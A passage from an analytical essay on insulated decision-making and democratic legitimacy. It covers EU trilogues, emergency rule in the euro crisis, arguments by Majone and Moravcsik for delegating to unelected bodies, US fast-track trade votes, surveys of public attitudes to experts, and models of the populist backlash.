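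They accepted that negotiators may explore fewer new ideas when everyone is watching, but thought openness was worth that loss in individual cases. Trilogues also deserve more credit than critics tend to give them, because some of the members who attend them dislike the law under negotiation.

### What the Ombudsman and the court required

In 2015 the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, who investigated complaints of poor administration by EU bodies, opened an inquiry into trilogues. The following July she asked the three institutions to publish meeting dates, general agendas, each side's opening position and the names of the decision-makers. She also wanted them to publish the four-column documents, but only after the talks had ended, because she thought negotiators needed some privacy to reach a deal.

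The European Ombudsman can only recommend changes. The institutions had already promised a joint database on the progress of laws, and in 2024 they launched the EU Law Tracker. It lets anyone see what stage a law has reached and find the official documents in one place. That helps people who want to know when to lobby, but it does not show them the compromise that negotiators are discussing that week.

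In 2015 Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official, asked the Parliament for the four-column documents from negotiations then under way. It released several, but withheld the fourth column, which contained the compromise text, from two documents about Europol, the EU's police agency. The Parliament argued that disclosure would bring public pressure on the negotiators and make agreement harder. De Capitani went to court to try to obtain the text.

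The General Court annulled that refusal in March 2018, ruling that an institution may not treat the fourth column as confidential by default. To withhold it, the institution must show that releasing the particular document would seriously harm the negotiations, and that the harm is foreseeable rather than hypothetical. The chance that citizens will object to a draft is not enough, because in a democracy they are entitled to object.

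The ruling was a clear legal victory, but it came almost two years after the Europol law had passed. Later applicants have a stronger right and a shorter wait. Even so, an institution has 15 working days to answer a request and another 15 if the applicant contests a refusal, while negotiators can rewrite a chapter in an evening. The judges could have shortened the delay only by ordering the institutions to publish drafts during negotiations, and De Capitani's case did not raise that question.

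### Laws prepared in a hurry

The Commission's own guidelines give citizens a say before it proposes a law, a stage that the rules on trilogues do not cover. For an important proposal, the guidelines normally call for a twelve-week public consultation and an assessment of the likely effects, but they allow exceptions when a matter is urgent.

O'Reilly's successor, Teresa Anjinho, examined how the Commission had used that exception. In November 2025 she found maladministration in its preparation of three sets of proposals, on companies' sustainability duties, farm policy and migrant smuggling. The Commission had not properly justified the urgency it cited for departing from its normal procedure. Its departments had about a day, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability proposal. She asked the Commission to define urgency, apply the exception consistently and record its reasons.

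That same month the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, without a full impact assessment. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July and postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The amendments took eight months to pass, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

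The deadline was real, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. It also made the package hard to amend, even though EU law does not ban amendments. A member of the European Parliament who wanted the postponement but disliked another provision was in much the same position as a member of Congress under fast track, because reopening the text risked missing the August date.

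### The euro crisis

After 2010, several eurozone governments could no longer borrow at rates they could afford. Other governments and EU bodies lent them money or bought their bonds, and in return asked for policy changes that elected parliaments would normally debate at length.

On 5 August 2011 the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), Jean-Claude Trichet, and his designated successor, Mario Draghi, sent a confidential letter to Italy's prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi. They asked Italy to balance its budget by 2013, make it easier to dismiss workers, move wage bargaining towards individual firms and open local public services to competition. They also asked the government to act by decree and parliament to ratify the measures by the end of September. Three days later the ECB began buying Italian government bonds, and many Italians believed the purchases depended on meeting the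 letter's demands. The newspaper Corriere della Sera published the letter at the end of September, after parliament had approved an austerity decree.

Voters had elected neither man, and the bank's formal task was to keep prices stable. Defenders can point out that the bank did not have to buy Italian bonds, and that a lender may reasonably care what a borrower does. But the bank used its letter to tell Italy how to run its wage bargaining and parliamentary timetable, which most lenders cannot do.

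Greece, Ireland, Portugal and later Cyprus took loans on conditions that each government negotiated with the troika, made up of officials from the Commission, the ECB and the International Monetary Fund. According to *Authority after Emergency Rule* (White, 2015), these agreements specified where to cut as well as how much, and public services featured prominently among the cuts. The agreements included major decisions on spending and welfare, which governments had earlier said would stay with elected national politicians because such choices take from some people and give to others.

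On 31 October 2011 the Greek prime minister, George Papandreou, announced a referendum on his country's second rescue package. German and French leaders told him that Greece would get no more money until it had voted, and that the vote would really be about staying in the euro. He dropped the plan within days and resigned. Lucas Papademos, a former vice-president of the ECB, replaced him on 11 November.

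Five days later Mario Monti, an economist and former European commissioner, took over from Berlusconi in Rome. White, in *Emergency Europe*, cites press reports that the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, had telephoned the Italian president beforehand, and he regards the call as outside interference. He accepts that domestic politics also played a part. Berlusconi had already lost his majority. Neither new prime minister had stood in an election, but Italians and Greeks never elect a prime minister directly, and both men won votes of confidence. Monti won one in December 2011 by 495 to 88.

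The left-wing party Syriza won Greece's January 2015 election by promising to end the loan conditions and keep the euro. When negotiations stalled, the party's leader, Alexis Tsipras, called a referendum on whether to accept the creditors' latest proposal. The ECB refused to increase its emergency lending to Greek banks, so the government closed them and limited cash withdrawals to 60 euros a day. On 5 July, 61 percent voted no. Eight days later Tsipras agreed to terms that many Greeks considered harsher than those voters had rejected.

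Syriza's defeat best illustrates Mair's argument, though he died before it happened. The party opposed a policy but not the Union or its currency. It won an election and then a referendum on that position, and still could not change the policy.

### Emergency rule and the Eurosceptic charge

Jonathan White, a political theorist at the London School of Economics, treats these events as a distinct way of governing, in which leaders depart from normal procedure and justify it by citing an exceptional and urgent threat. He distinguishes this from the crisis itself, since a government can handle a serious crisis through its ordinary institutions.

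Some scholars accept emergency measures if they aim only to restore the earlier situation, are temporary, and are used by people who answer to voters in normal times. White takes no position on whether these conditions are sufficient, but he thinks the measures taken in the euro crisis did not meet them. The Fiscal Compact of 2012, a treaty negotiated during the crisis, requires countries to put strict deficit limits into national law permanently. Merkel said that a new parliamentary majority would not be able to change them. White is most bothered that a choice about values then passes for a technical necessity. Cutting pensions instead of defaulting on bondholders is a choice between groups of people, but politicians who questioned it were attacked for playing politics during an emergency.

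In a later essay, *Emergency Europe after Covid-19*, White connects this to hostility towards the EU. He writes that "[e]mergency rule can nourish anti-system politics" and gives two reasons.

The first problem is that in a crisis a few leaders decide things in informal meetings such as the Eurogroup, a gathering of euro-area finance ministers that keeps few public records. Far-right parties say that a closed circle of national and European politicians runs everything for its own benefit. When a small circle really is making the decisions, and nobody can say who is in charge, these parties can easily find evidence for their claim. This argument draws on Alexander Hamilton, who warned in the 1780s that when several people share executive power, the public cannot tell whom to blame.

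His second reason is that leaders keep taking drastic action while saying that the markets or the virus left them no choice. A party that promises to take back control then offers voters something they have been missing, even if it has no idea what to do afterwards. White thinks the Brexit campaign and later protests against pandemic lockdowns both expressed this outlook.

The argument holds even if Eurosceptics are wrong about the EU. A finance minister may act in good faith in an informal meeting, and a populist may still describe the meeting accurately enough to persuade people. The argument is therefore more useful to defenders of the EU than the claim that populists were partly right.

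Brexit is a weaker example than it appears. Britain did not use the euro, and no troika told it what to cut. *Emergency Europe* describes the "emergency budget" that an elected British government announced on its own initiative in 2010, so British voters who resented that style of government could blame their own. White identifies a similarity between how leaders governed and what their opponents said, but he gives no figures for how many voters this influenced.

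White (2023), in *Constitutionalising the EU in an age of emergencies*, opposes the usual remedy of writing limited emergency powers into EU law. Such powers made sense in ancient Rome, where a dictator served for a military campaign that would end with the season. Europe's crises grow out of long-standing economic and political problems and have no obvious end. Leaders who know they can call on special powers also have less reason to deal with those problems early. White would prefer to abolish bodies such as the Eurogroup, make the Commission a proper government and have it answer to a stronger Parliament. That would at least show people whom to blame, but it would require a treaty change that few governments want.

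In May 2025 the Council made another exception when it used a treaty article meant for severe economic difficulties to set up a 150 billion euro defence loan fund. That article gives the Parliament no vote, and the Parliament took the Council to court over the decision.

### How free were the national votes?

Defenders of the euro-crisis measures can rightly reply that elected governments negotiated the programmes and national parliaments approved most of them. White concedes this, but calls parliamentary approval and judicial review "rather formalistic guarantees". He thinks a vote matters only if legislators can debate a measure beforehand and have a real chance of changing or rejecting it.

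The Greek vote of July 2015 was barely free by that standard. Under the leaders' agreement of 13 July, parliament had to raise sales taxes and begin pension cuts by 15 July before talks on a new loan could start. The agreement also required the government to agree future bills in the relevant areas with the creditors before showing them to parliament or the public. The banks were shut, and almost everyone expected a no vote to mean leaving the euro. The measures passed by 229 to 64, with many of Tsipras's own MPs voting against and the opposition parties in favour.

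Portuguese voters had little more choice in 2011. Their parliament rejected an austerity package in March, the government fell, and the country had to ask for a loan. The three largest parties all accepted the loan conditions before the June election, so voters could replace the government but had little influence over its programme.

In March 2013 the parliament of Cyprus rejected a bailout plan, with no member voting for it. The plan would have taken 6.75 percent of bank deposits below 100,000 euros, which the state was supposed to insure, and 9.9 percent of larger ones. Two days later the ECB announced that it would stop emergency lending to Cypriot banks on 25 March unless the country had a bailout programme. The government and its creditors then agreed on a second plan, which spared small depositors and took far more from large ones at the two biggest banks. They carried it out under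 a banking law that parliament had passed a few days earlier, which avoided another vote on the losses.

Cypriot legislators had more power than the critics usually acknowledge, because their refusal protected tens of thousands of ordinary savers. But they had only a few days to use it, and their creditors responded by arranging the next deal so that the legislators could not use it again.

Parliaments in the lending countries had more freedom to decide. When the German government tried to let a small committee approve urgent bail-out decisions, the Constitutional Court ruled in February 2012 that the full parliament must normally decide. Every later Greek programme needed that parliament's approval, and ministers negotiated with that in mind. But even a lending country's parliament could come under heavy pressure. Slovakia's parliament rejected an enlargement of the euro rescue fund on 11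 October 2011, which brought down the government. It approved the enlargement two days later, after the opposition had obtained an early election.

White counts the equality of states among the norms that the crisis measures broke, and these votes support his claim. If German legislators refused, most of the immediate harm would fall on someone else, whereas Greek legislators would have suffered it themselves.

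The defenders' best argument is that Greeks who voted no in the referendum were voting on other people's money. Governments in Berlin, Bratislava and Helsinki also had voters, many of whom opposed lending Greece anything, and a majority in one country cannot oblige taxpayers in eighteen others to accept its terms. If each nation's vote counts only at home, somebody has to settle conflicts between those votes, and in 2015 heads of government did so in an all-night meeting. Follesdal and Hix would have wanted Greek and German voters to take part in the same election, with parties in both countries campaigning for and against the same programme.

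## The case for insulated decisions

Defenders of insulated procedures doubt that elections are the right way to make every public decision, even if a shared European election might have settled the quarrel between Greek and German voters. They point out that elected politicians created most of the courts, central banks and trade procedures that critics object to. Defenders say the politicians did this because they knew that they or their successors would otherwise break promises that most voters wanted kept.

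### Promises a majority cannot keep

A water company spends heavily on pipes and treatment works that it cannot move or put to any other use. Once the pipes are in the ground, a government facing an election can make the company charge less than the long-run cost of supplying water. Customers will be pleased, and the company will keep pumping because it would lose more by stopping. But it will build as little as possible from then on, and other investors will become more cautious.

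*The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone, 1998) uses utilities to explain why legislators give power to officials they cannot easily overrule. A government holds office for a limited time and cannot bind the next one, so investors have reason to doubt even its sincere promises. They are more likely to believe a promise about prices if an independent regulator sets those prices. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty American states set up commissions to regulate utilities, which cities had regulated until then. Some economic historians think the states wanted to stop cities from imposing terms that would scare off investment.

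Majone found the more familiar explanation, that politicians lack expertise, incomplete. He noted that legislators write very detailed tax laws when they want to and can hire advisers when they need them.

Governments also have trouble trusting one another. If several countries agree to fine polluting factories, each will suspect the others of being lenient with their own factories, and supervision by the European Commission can reassure them all. The economist Dani Rodrik, writing for Social Europe in 2018, used the term "democratic delegation" for arrangements in which voters restrict their own choices to get better results. Italians accepted tighter limits than most when they joined the euro, because their government could no longer devalue the currency or choose its own inflation target.

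Majone wanted to delegate only certain tasks, namely regulating utilities, policing competition, setting environmental and safety standards, and keeping prices stable. He thought that good decisions on these matters could make society as a whole better off, and that outsiders could check the results against a stated aim. He thought elected majorities should make the decisions whose main purpose is to take from one group and give to another, such as most decisions about taxes and pensions.

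He also thought it a mistake to make regulators answer to voters, because they would then face the same temptation as the politicians they had replaced. He wanted legislators to give regulators a narrow mandate and make them hold hearings and publish their reasons, and he wanted courts to check that they had kept to the law. His model was the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which judges had made stricter over the years.

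He found that much of Europe fell short of that standard. English law gave regulators an incentive not to explain their decisions, since a court could hardly review unstated reasons. Ministers also put pressure on regulators in private. The first head of the National Rivers Authority, which policed water pollution in England and Wales, resigned, allegedly because a minister had pressed for lenient treatment of a textile firm near the minister's constituency. A regulator in that position has too little independence and too little public accountability, so reformers could increase both.

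Majone conceded that when elected politicians delegate their powers, they cannot pass on the legitimacy they gained by winning an election.

### Decisions with winners and losers

Majone's argument is hardest to apply when a decision is good for society overall but bad for some people. Suppose a regulator lets a water company raise its bills to pay for new sewers. The higher bills cost a region 60 million euros and the cleaner water is worth 100 million, but everyone pays while most of the benefit goes to towns on the coast. The coastal towns could compensate the inland ones and still be better off. The regulator can't make them do so, so compensation depends on the legislature, and by Majone's own theory the inland towns have little reason to believe a legislature's promises.

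American trade policy shows the same problem. Congress allowed its main programme of aid for workers displaced by imports to lapse in 2022, while the country's commitments to foreign governments and exporters under trade agreements stayed in force.

Follesdal and Hix objected that many EU policies have losers of this kind, so few of them belong in Majone's category. Majone could answer that almost every public decision has some losers, and that what matters is whether officials were told to pursue a common aim or to choose between groups. This answer works tolerably well for food safety but less well for central banking. When a central bank raises interest rates to bring down inflation, borrowers pay more, savers gain and some people lose their jobs. Majone thought the European Central Bank's legitimacy problem was manageable because anyone can compare inflation with the bank's objective.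 People can judge from this comparison whether the bank did its job, but not whether lower inflation was worth the unemployment. An elected body ought to have made that choice when it set the objective. But the EU treaties require only that the bank maintain price stability, and the bank itself chose the figure of 2 percent.

By 2014 Majone no longer thought that the EU met his conditions. In *From Regulatory State to a Democratic Default*, he recalled warning in 1996 that doubts about unelected bodies would grow as their role grew. Since then the Commission had taken on so many different jobs that voters could not tell how well it was doing any of them, and the euro crisis had given it a say over national budgets.

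Under the new rules, a eurozone government had to send its draft budget to the Commission and the other finance ministers by 15 October. The Commission gave its opinion by the end of November, and the national parliament then had a month to pass the budget. In 2011 the finance committee of the German parliament discussed Ireland's budget plans before the Irish parliament had seen them. Majone thought the EU was moving from a democratic deficit towards what he called a democratic default.

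His theory had always excluded taxing and spending, so this does not refute it, but it does show how hard that boundary is to maintain. The governments that had promised to leave budgets to elected politicians broke that promise in a crisis, for much the same reasons they would have broken a promise to a water company.

*The crisis of long-termism* raises a related difficulty. The Commission, the EU's court and the European Central Bank built their authority by claiming they could look further ahead than governments worried about the next election. That claim is harder to sustain when these institutions spend years improvising from one emergency to the next.

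### Judging the EU against real democracies

Moravcsik, an American political scientist, defends the Union on different grounds. He thinks its critics compare it with an ideal democracy that exists nowhere, and that it does well enough compared with actual democracies. Majone agreed with him for a time. In a reply to Moravcsik available from the Jacques Delors Institute (2018), Majone said they both considered the democratic deficit largely a "pseudo-problem", though he thought Moravcsik too optimistic about the Union's future.

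Much of *In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'* (Moravcsik, 2002) describes the limits on the EU's power. The EU's revenue was capped at about 1.3 percent of the member economies' output, or 2 to 3 percent of what national and local governments spent. It had no army or police force, and national officials carried out most of its rules. It employed fewer people than a modest European city, and about one-fortieth as many as the comparable civilian workforce of the US federal government.

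Even within its powers, the EU could act only with very broad support. An ordinary law needed at least 74 percent of the weighted votes in the Council, more than most countries require to amend their constitutions. It also had to get past the Commission and the Parliament, and national authorities then had to implement it. Changing the treaties required every government to agree and every country to ratify. He thought nobody could keep information to themselves for long, because hundreds of ministers and members of Parliament and thousands of national officials were involved.

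Moravcsik admitted that EU officials have more discretion in some areas, mainly central banking, constitutional law, competition cases, technical regulation and trade talks. But most democracies keep these matters away from day-to-day politics, and leave schools, pensions and policing to elected politicians. Because the EU took on the first group and left most of the second to its members, it looks less democratic than a national government that handles both. Moravcsik did not find this alarming, since it reflects how the tasks are divided. He made an exception for the European Central Bank, which he considered more independent than any national central bank, without clear justification.

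He also doubted that more participation would make people trust the Union more. Courts and administrative agencies are often more popular than legislatures. None of the five issues that mattered most to voters in most Western European countries (health care, education, law and order, pensions and social security, and taxation) was mainly an EU responsibility. He thought that asking people to vote on matters they had not considered would produce results like the Irish referendum of June 2001, in which 54 percent rejected the Treaty of Nice on a turnout of about 35 percent.

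The political scientist Philippe Schmitter had proposed giving voters a bigger stake by replacing farm subsidies and regional aid with a guaranteed income for the poorest third of Europeans. Moravcsik accepted that this would get people's attention, but he expected it to cause more conflict than Europe had seen for generations, and perhaps to break up the Union.

The turnout figures partly support him. The Parliament gained power at almost every treaty change, yet turnout in its elections fell from 62 percent in 1979 to just under 43 percent in 2014. It rose to about 51 percent in 2019, after arguments over migration and Brexit gave people more reason to care. Political conflict seems to have affected turnout more than the Parliament's formal powers did. That also supports the critics, who say voters take an interest once politicians fight over Europe. Irish voters approved the Treaty of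 Nice at a second referendum in 2002, after a fuller campaign and with a higher turnout.

The comparison with national democracies leaves out how easily voters can reverse a decision. If the British Parliament regrets making the Bank of England independent, it can take the power back with an ordinary law. No majority in any one country can do that to the European Central Bank, because its independence is written into treaties that governments can amend only unanimously. Moravcsik lists the unanimity rule among the protections against an overbearing Union, but the rule makes existing powers as hard to withdraw as new ones are to grant.

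His inventory is also out of date. He expected the arrangements of 2002 to last "barring a severe crisis", and several such crises followed. Loan conditions extended to pensions and taxation, two of the five issues he had counted as national. In 2020 the governments agreed unanimously, as he would have predicted, to let the Commission borrow up to 750 billion euros for a recovery fund. The EU is still far weaker than a state, but his defence depends on it doing little of what voters care about, so the defence weakens each time the EU does more.

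### Why trade partners want an up-or-down vote

A government that opens its market to American beef will anger its own farmers, but it may accept that in return for lower American tariffs on its cars. If Congress can restore those tariffs afterwards, the government may anger its farmers and get nothing in return. A prudent negotiator therefore holds back a concession for the second round of bargaining. The Americans expect this and hold something back too, so the two governments reach a smaller agreement than they could have.

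At the end of the Kennedy Round of world trade talks in 1967, American negotiators agreed to seek an end to a customs rule that raised duties on some imported chemicals. In exchange, European governments promised further cuts of their own. Congress never approved the change, and that part of the bargain collapsed. Congress adopted fast track in 1974.

The other half of the defence concerns the lobbying of Congress. Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, argues that producers who would lose from imports organise and lobby, while the far larger number of people who would gain hardly notice. Fast track lets the president act for the majority against those producers. Moravcsik adds that many Europeans who complain of a democratic deficit at home also want the United States to keep fast track.

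To see how amendments could undo a deal that everyone wants, imagine a legislature of five members, each representing a district with one protected industry. The protection is worth 3 to that district and costs each of the other four districts 1. A trade agreement would end all five protections, so every district would lose 3 and gain 4, a net gain of 1.

If one member moves to exempt her own industry, she loses by four votes to one. But three members can promise to vote for one another's exemptions. Each of their districts then keeps the 3 from its own industry and loses only 2 from the other two exemptions, so its gain rises from 1 to 2. The two districts left out are each 2 worse off than with no agreement, so their members have a strong reason to bargain for exemptions too. If all five industries are exempted, nothing remains of the agreement and every district gains 0. Under an up-or-down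 vote, all five members would have approved the agreement and every district would have gained 1.

Something close to this happened in 1929 and 1930, when Congress wrote the Smoot–Hawley tariff. Members backed tariffs for one another's industries in return for the same support, and the Senate made more than 1,200 amendments to the House bill. In 1934 Congress began to let the president negotiate tariff cuts. Members who accept a ban on amendments give up the chance to help their own districts so that other members can't help theirs either.

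The five-member example and the earlier one with 100 members describe the same ban on amendments. In the five-member example, the ban stops members from adding exemptions that harm almost everyone, while in the earlier one it stops them from removing a clause that most of them oppose. Which example is more realistic depends on who influenced the text before it reached Congress. An industry that cannot win an amendment can lobby the negotiators instead, as American sugar growers did successfully in the 2004 agreement with Australia. That agreement gave Australian sugar no new access to the US market, and because fast track was in force, no member of Congress could move to put sugar back in.

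The companies and trade associations that dominated the advisory committees were well placed to influence the president's negotiators. This is a serious problem for Moravcsik's version of the argument, which assumes that a president is harder for a single industry to capture than Congress is. The assumption has some merit, because a president needs votes across the whole country.

The claim about final offers is also too strong if it means that partners will never reopen a text. Peru and Colombia signed agreements with the United States in 2006, then accepted new provisions on labour, the environment and medicines in 2007, after Democrats had won control of Congress. Mexico and Canada did much the same in 2019. Jordan signed in 2000, when there was no fast-track law, and Congress approved the agreement as an ordinary bill. But Jordan's economy was too small to threaten many American producers,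 and the other countries were negotiating with a few congressional leaders who could promise that the changes would be the last. A partner facing 535 legislators with separate demands would have had more reason to hold back concessions.

### What citizens say they want

The critics usually take it for granted that people want more say over decisions. The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse tested this in *Stealth Democracy* (2002), using eight focus groups and a Gallup survey of 1,266 American adults in 1998. The survey asked people whether they agreed with four statements:

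| Statement, in short | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Elected officials should stop talking and take action | 86% |
| Compromise in politics is really selling out one's principles | 60% |
| Government would run better if successful business people made the decisions | 32% |
| Government would run better if unelected, independent experts made the decisions | 31% |

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse concluded that most Americans did not want to spend more time on politics. These Americans disliked watching politicians argue, and assumed that most of the arguing was about self-interest because they believed sensible people broadly agreed on what the country needed. They wanted to be able to step in if something went badly wrong, but otherwise hoped to leave decisions to capable people who understood ordinary lives and gained nothing from those decisions. The book's title, *Stealth Democracy*, compares this to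 a stealth aircraft, because people wanted democratic control to exist but did not want to have to see it most of the time.

Fewer than a third agreed with the statement about experts, so the survey is weak evidence that Americans wanted experts to rule and better evidence that they resented politicians who seemed to be out for themselves. In *Who Wants to Deliberate—and Why?*, Neblo and colleagues (2010) also found people far more willing to take part in political discussion than Hibbing and Theiss-Morse would have predicted. The most interested were often those who avoided ordinary party politics, so some of the apparent apathy may have been distaste for the kind of participation on offer.

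Later international surveys found more support for experts. In 2017 the Pew Research Center asked people in 38 countries about a system in which experts, not elected officials, decide what is best for the country. In the median country, 49 percent called it a good way to govern. When Pew asked again in 24 countries in 2023, the median was 58 percent. The two sets of countries differ, so the rise may be smaller than it looks. But median support for representative democracy was 78 percent in the first survey and 77 percent in the second, so many people must have approved of both systems.

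Ganuza and Font (2020), in *Experts in Government*, used a representative survey and ten focus groups to examine that apparent contradiction in Spain. Most people wanted experts to have a larger role within representative government, not to replace it. The role they wanted for experts is closer to that of Majone's regulators than to that of a cabinet of professors.

Support for experts also seems to depend on what people think of the alternative. Bertsou and Pastorella (2017), in *Technocratic Attitudes*, found that Europeans who distrusted their political institutions were more likely to favour decisions by experts. Bertsou and Caramani (2022), in *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, surveyed nine European democracies and identified a group of citizens with a distinctly technocratic outlook, who shared populists' dislike of party politics but, unlike populists, thought that government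 needed people with special knowledge. This group is a more reliable source of support for independent agencies than people who simply want politicians out of the way, because the latter may turn against experts too.

These surveys asked about experts in general, and people may react differently once they know what the experts would decide. *Parliament, People or Technocrats?* (Beiser-McGrath, Huber, Bernauer and Koubi, 2022) tested this with survey experiments in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Whether people wanted to move a decision from parliament to experts depended partly on how close the experts' position was to their own, and they had reason to care more about that gap on issues that mattered to them. Some of the support for independent experts therefore comes from people expecting to like the result.

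The findings give defenders reason to think that many people will accept decisions they had no part in if they believe the decision-makers had nothing to gain. People need some way of knowing this, so the published reasons and court review that Majone insists on matter for public acceptance as well as for legal propriety.

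## Whether procedures or outcomes fed the populist vote

Donald Trump won the US presidency in 2016, and populist parties won an average of 22 percent of the vote in 33 European countries in 2018. Scholars disagree about whether these voters were reacting to how governments had made decisions or to the results of those decisions.

If procedures caused the backlash, it should appear wherever governments insulated decisions from voters, even where nobody lost income, and it should be weaker where an open legislature imposed the losses. If outcomes caused it, it should appear wherever people lost income, however the decision was made, and an insulated procedure that leaves most people better off should provoke little anger.

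These predictions are hard to test because insulated procedures and economic losses often occur together. Congress approved NAFTA under fast track, and factory towns lost jobs because of the agreement. Greece's creditors negotiated behind closed doors and also demanded pension cuts. Many scholars add a third cause, resentment of immigration and changing social values, but this doesn't settle the question either, because a voter may object to immigration itself or to never having been asked about it.

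### The argument from institutions

The political scientist Michael Zürn gives one of the fullest versions of the procedural explanation. He begins after the Second World War, when unions accepted open markets and employers accepted the welfare state. In his account, the main parties of left and right moved towards the centre and became hard to tell apart, and voters began to feel that politicians no longer listened to them.

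Politicians responded by handing decisions to courts, central banks, regulators and international organisations, which people still trusted. This reassured investors and gave politicians someone else to blame for unpopular policies. But these institutions tended to favour open borders, individual rights and low inflation. People who wanted other policies came to believe they couldn't get them through any election, and populist parties offered to speak for this "silent majority". Zürn thinks the belief that a policy can't be changed matters more than the policy itself.

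He checks each step against data from sixteen countries that were electoral democracies in the early 2000s:

- **Trust.** The share of Americans who said politicians cared what people think fell from over 70 percent in 1958 to just over 30 percent in 2004. Confidence in parliament fell in most of the sixteen countries from the early 1980s.
- **Delegation.** An index of the power of regulators, central banks and international organisations more than doubled between the late 1970s and the early 2000s.
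- **Bias.** Researchers coded 11,810 public statements about borders and international authority on a scale from 1 (most open) to 4 (most closed). Legislators averaged about 2.1, judges and experts between 1.6 and 1.7, and representatives of international organisations 1.5.
- **Votes.** Support for authoritarian populist parties began to rise in the 1990s, about a decade after delegation took off.

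The order of events fits Zürn's account, but the link between delegation and votes is weak. The correlation between the index and the populist vote share is 0.227, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. He says this understates the connection, because the series ends before Trump's election and the rise of Vox in Spain. The larger problem is that many other things, including imports from China, grew over the same decades and would show a similar pattern. He describes his work as a plausibility check and does not claim to have rigorously tested cause and effect.

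The figures on bias also complicate the story, because they show that governments, most of them elected, were about as favourable to open borders as judges and experts. Someone who wanted tighter borders in 2005 therefore had a complaint against her elected government as well as against judges and experts.

Zürn raises good questions for anyone who thinks outcomes explain everything. Why are populist parties about as strong in Scandinavia as in English-speaking countries, where inequality is much greater? Why did populists win in Poland and Turkey after years of rapid growth? And why didn't people who had lost income vote for left-wing parties that promised them more protection? The second question has a partial answer, since a country's economy can grow while some of its towns decline. The third is harder, and economic loss alone does not explain why these voters didn't choose the left.

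Mounk (2018), in *The Undemocratic Dilemma*, makes a similar argument about agencies, central banks, courts and trade treaties. Eight of 22 democracies let courts review legislation in 1930, and 21 of the 22 do now. But an arrangement that nearly every country has adopted can't explain why populists do well in some countries and badly in others.

Mounk also thinks legislatures ignore the public on matters they still control. He blames the cost of elections, the growth of lobbying (reported lobbying spending in Washington doubled to $3.2 billion between 2000 and 2015) and legislators' own wealth and education. If he is right, returning decisions to legislatures may not satisfy people who feel unheard, because they feel that legislatures ignore them too.

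### Two models of the backlash

In an article for ProMarket, the economist Gabriele Gratton and the political scientist Jacob Edenhofer explain the backlash without supposing that experts did anything wrong. They assume that experts always choose the policy that produces the most total welfare. They don't believe this of real experts, but want to show that conflict would arise even if it were true.

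In their example, policy A gives 60 voters 11 each and the other 40 nothing, while policy B gives all 100 voters 10 each. A majority vote chooses A, worth 660 in total, but experts choose B, worth 1,000.

A majority might still hand power to experts as insurance. One of the 60 may fear being on the losing side next time. If her chance of staying in the majority is *q*, majority rule gives her 11*q* on average, while the experts give her 10 for certain. She prefers the experts unless *q* is greater than 10/11, or about 91 percent. When everyone is unsure of the future and the experts favour different groups at different times, every majority lets the experts decide, but a majority that is confident of lasting keeps power for itself.

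Delegation is unstable when experts keep favouring the same people. Suppose the 40 win power for one term because many of the 60 don't vote. The 40 lose nothing by handing the issue to experts, who will choose B anyway, and doing so protects them when the 60 return to office. Each of the 60 then gets 10 instead of 11 because the experts still decide. If the 60 expect to stay in office, they take the decision back, and the 40 hand it to the experts again the next time they win.

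A distinction that Edenhofer and Edenhofer drew in a presentation to a German state ministry therefore matters more in the model. A majority can use delegation to stop itself from breaking its own promises, as in Majone's example of the water company. It can also use delegation to keep its policies in place after it loses power, and only this use gives a later majority a reason to feel cheated.

Germany's "debt brake" shows how the first use can turn into the second. In 2009 both main parties supported the rule, which limits federal borrowing to 0.35 percent of national output. UNSW BusinessThink's *The democracy seesaw*, which summarises the research, dates the Social Democrats' turn against it to a strict Constitutional Court ruling in late 2023. The ruling suggested that the debt brake would regularly favour people who wanted less spending. In March 2025 parliament loosened the brake with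 the votes of mainstream parties. The case fits the model but doesn't test it, and populists didn't lead the change.

In *Drain the Swamp*, Gratton and Lee (2025) ask why voters would replace experienced officials with novices they know will run public services worse. In their model, voters and officials want the same thing once the facts are clear, but officials must sometimes decide on a costly emergency measure before then. Because officials have secure jobs, a measure that shuts down part of the economy hurts them less than it hurts most voters, so they are willing to act on weaker evidence than most voters would.

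Voters can't see what an official knew when she imposed a measure, although a journalist or a parliamentary inquiry may reveal it later. They can stop the measure only by replacing her. If she nearly always detects real threats, they have no reason to replace her, because she has no reason to act when she has detected nothing. If she misses many threats, she may be tempted to act just in case, so voters begin to mistrust her. But if she also runs ordinary services very well, voters would lose too much by replacing her, and she can do as she likes.

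Between those extremes, two kinds of populism can appear. In one, voters dismiss officials only after learning that the officials acted without evidence. In the other, voters sometimes dismiss officials without knowing whether they acted on evidence, and so remove some who were right.

In this model, protecting officials from dismissal can make a well-functioning democracy work worse. Officials there behave partly because voters could remove them, so weakening that threat makes misbehaviour more tempting. Where voters already dismiss officials on suspicion, a little more protection leads voters to attempt dismissals more often and to succeed more often. With a great deal of protection, officials always ignore their instructions, and voters keep trying to remove them but mostly fail.

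Gratton and Lee then look at surveys from across Europe between 2017 and 2022. People with less confidence in the civil service were more likely to support anti-elite parties, but the estimate fell from about 5.8 points to 2.3 once Gratton and Lee accounted for ideology and confidence in parties and parliament. Lack of confidence in parliament had a stronger association, of 5.5 points. If insulation were the main grievance, one would expect confidence in the civil service to matter more than confidence in parliament, which voters can replace. The surveys also can't show whether distrust leads people to support populist parties or results from that support.

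Voters in both models care about who decides only because it affects what gets decided. In the first, the 60 want their power back because they are getting 10 instead of 11. In the second, voters dismiss officials to avoid a measure they think they don't need. Both models therefore support the procedural explanation less than they first appear to.

### What trade losses did to votes

Economists have measured how economic losses affected voting by comparing otherwise similar places that suffered different losses. When imports from China grew after 2000, for example, they hurt towns that made furniture or toys much more than towns that made aircraft.

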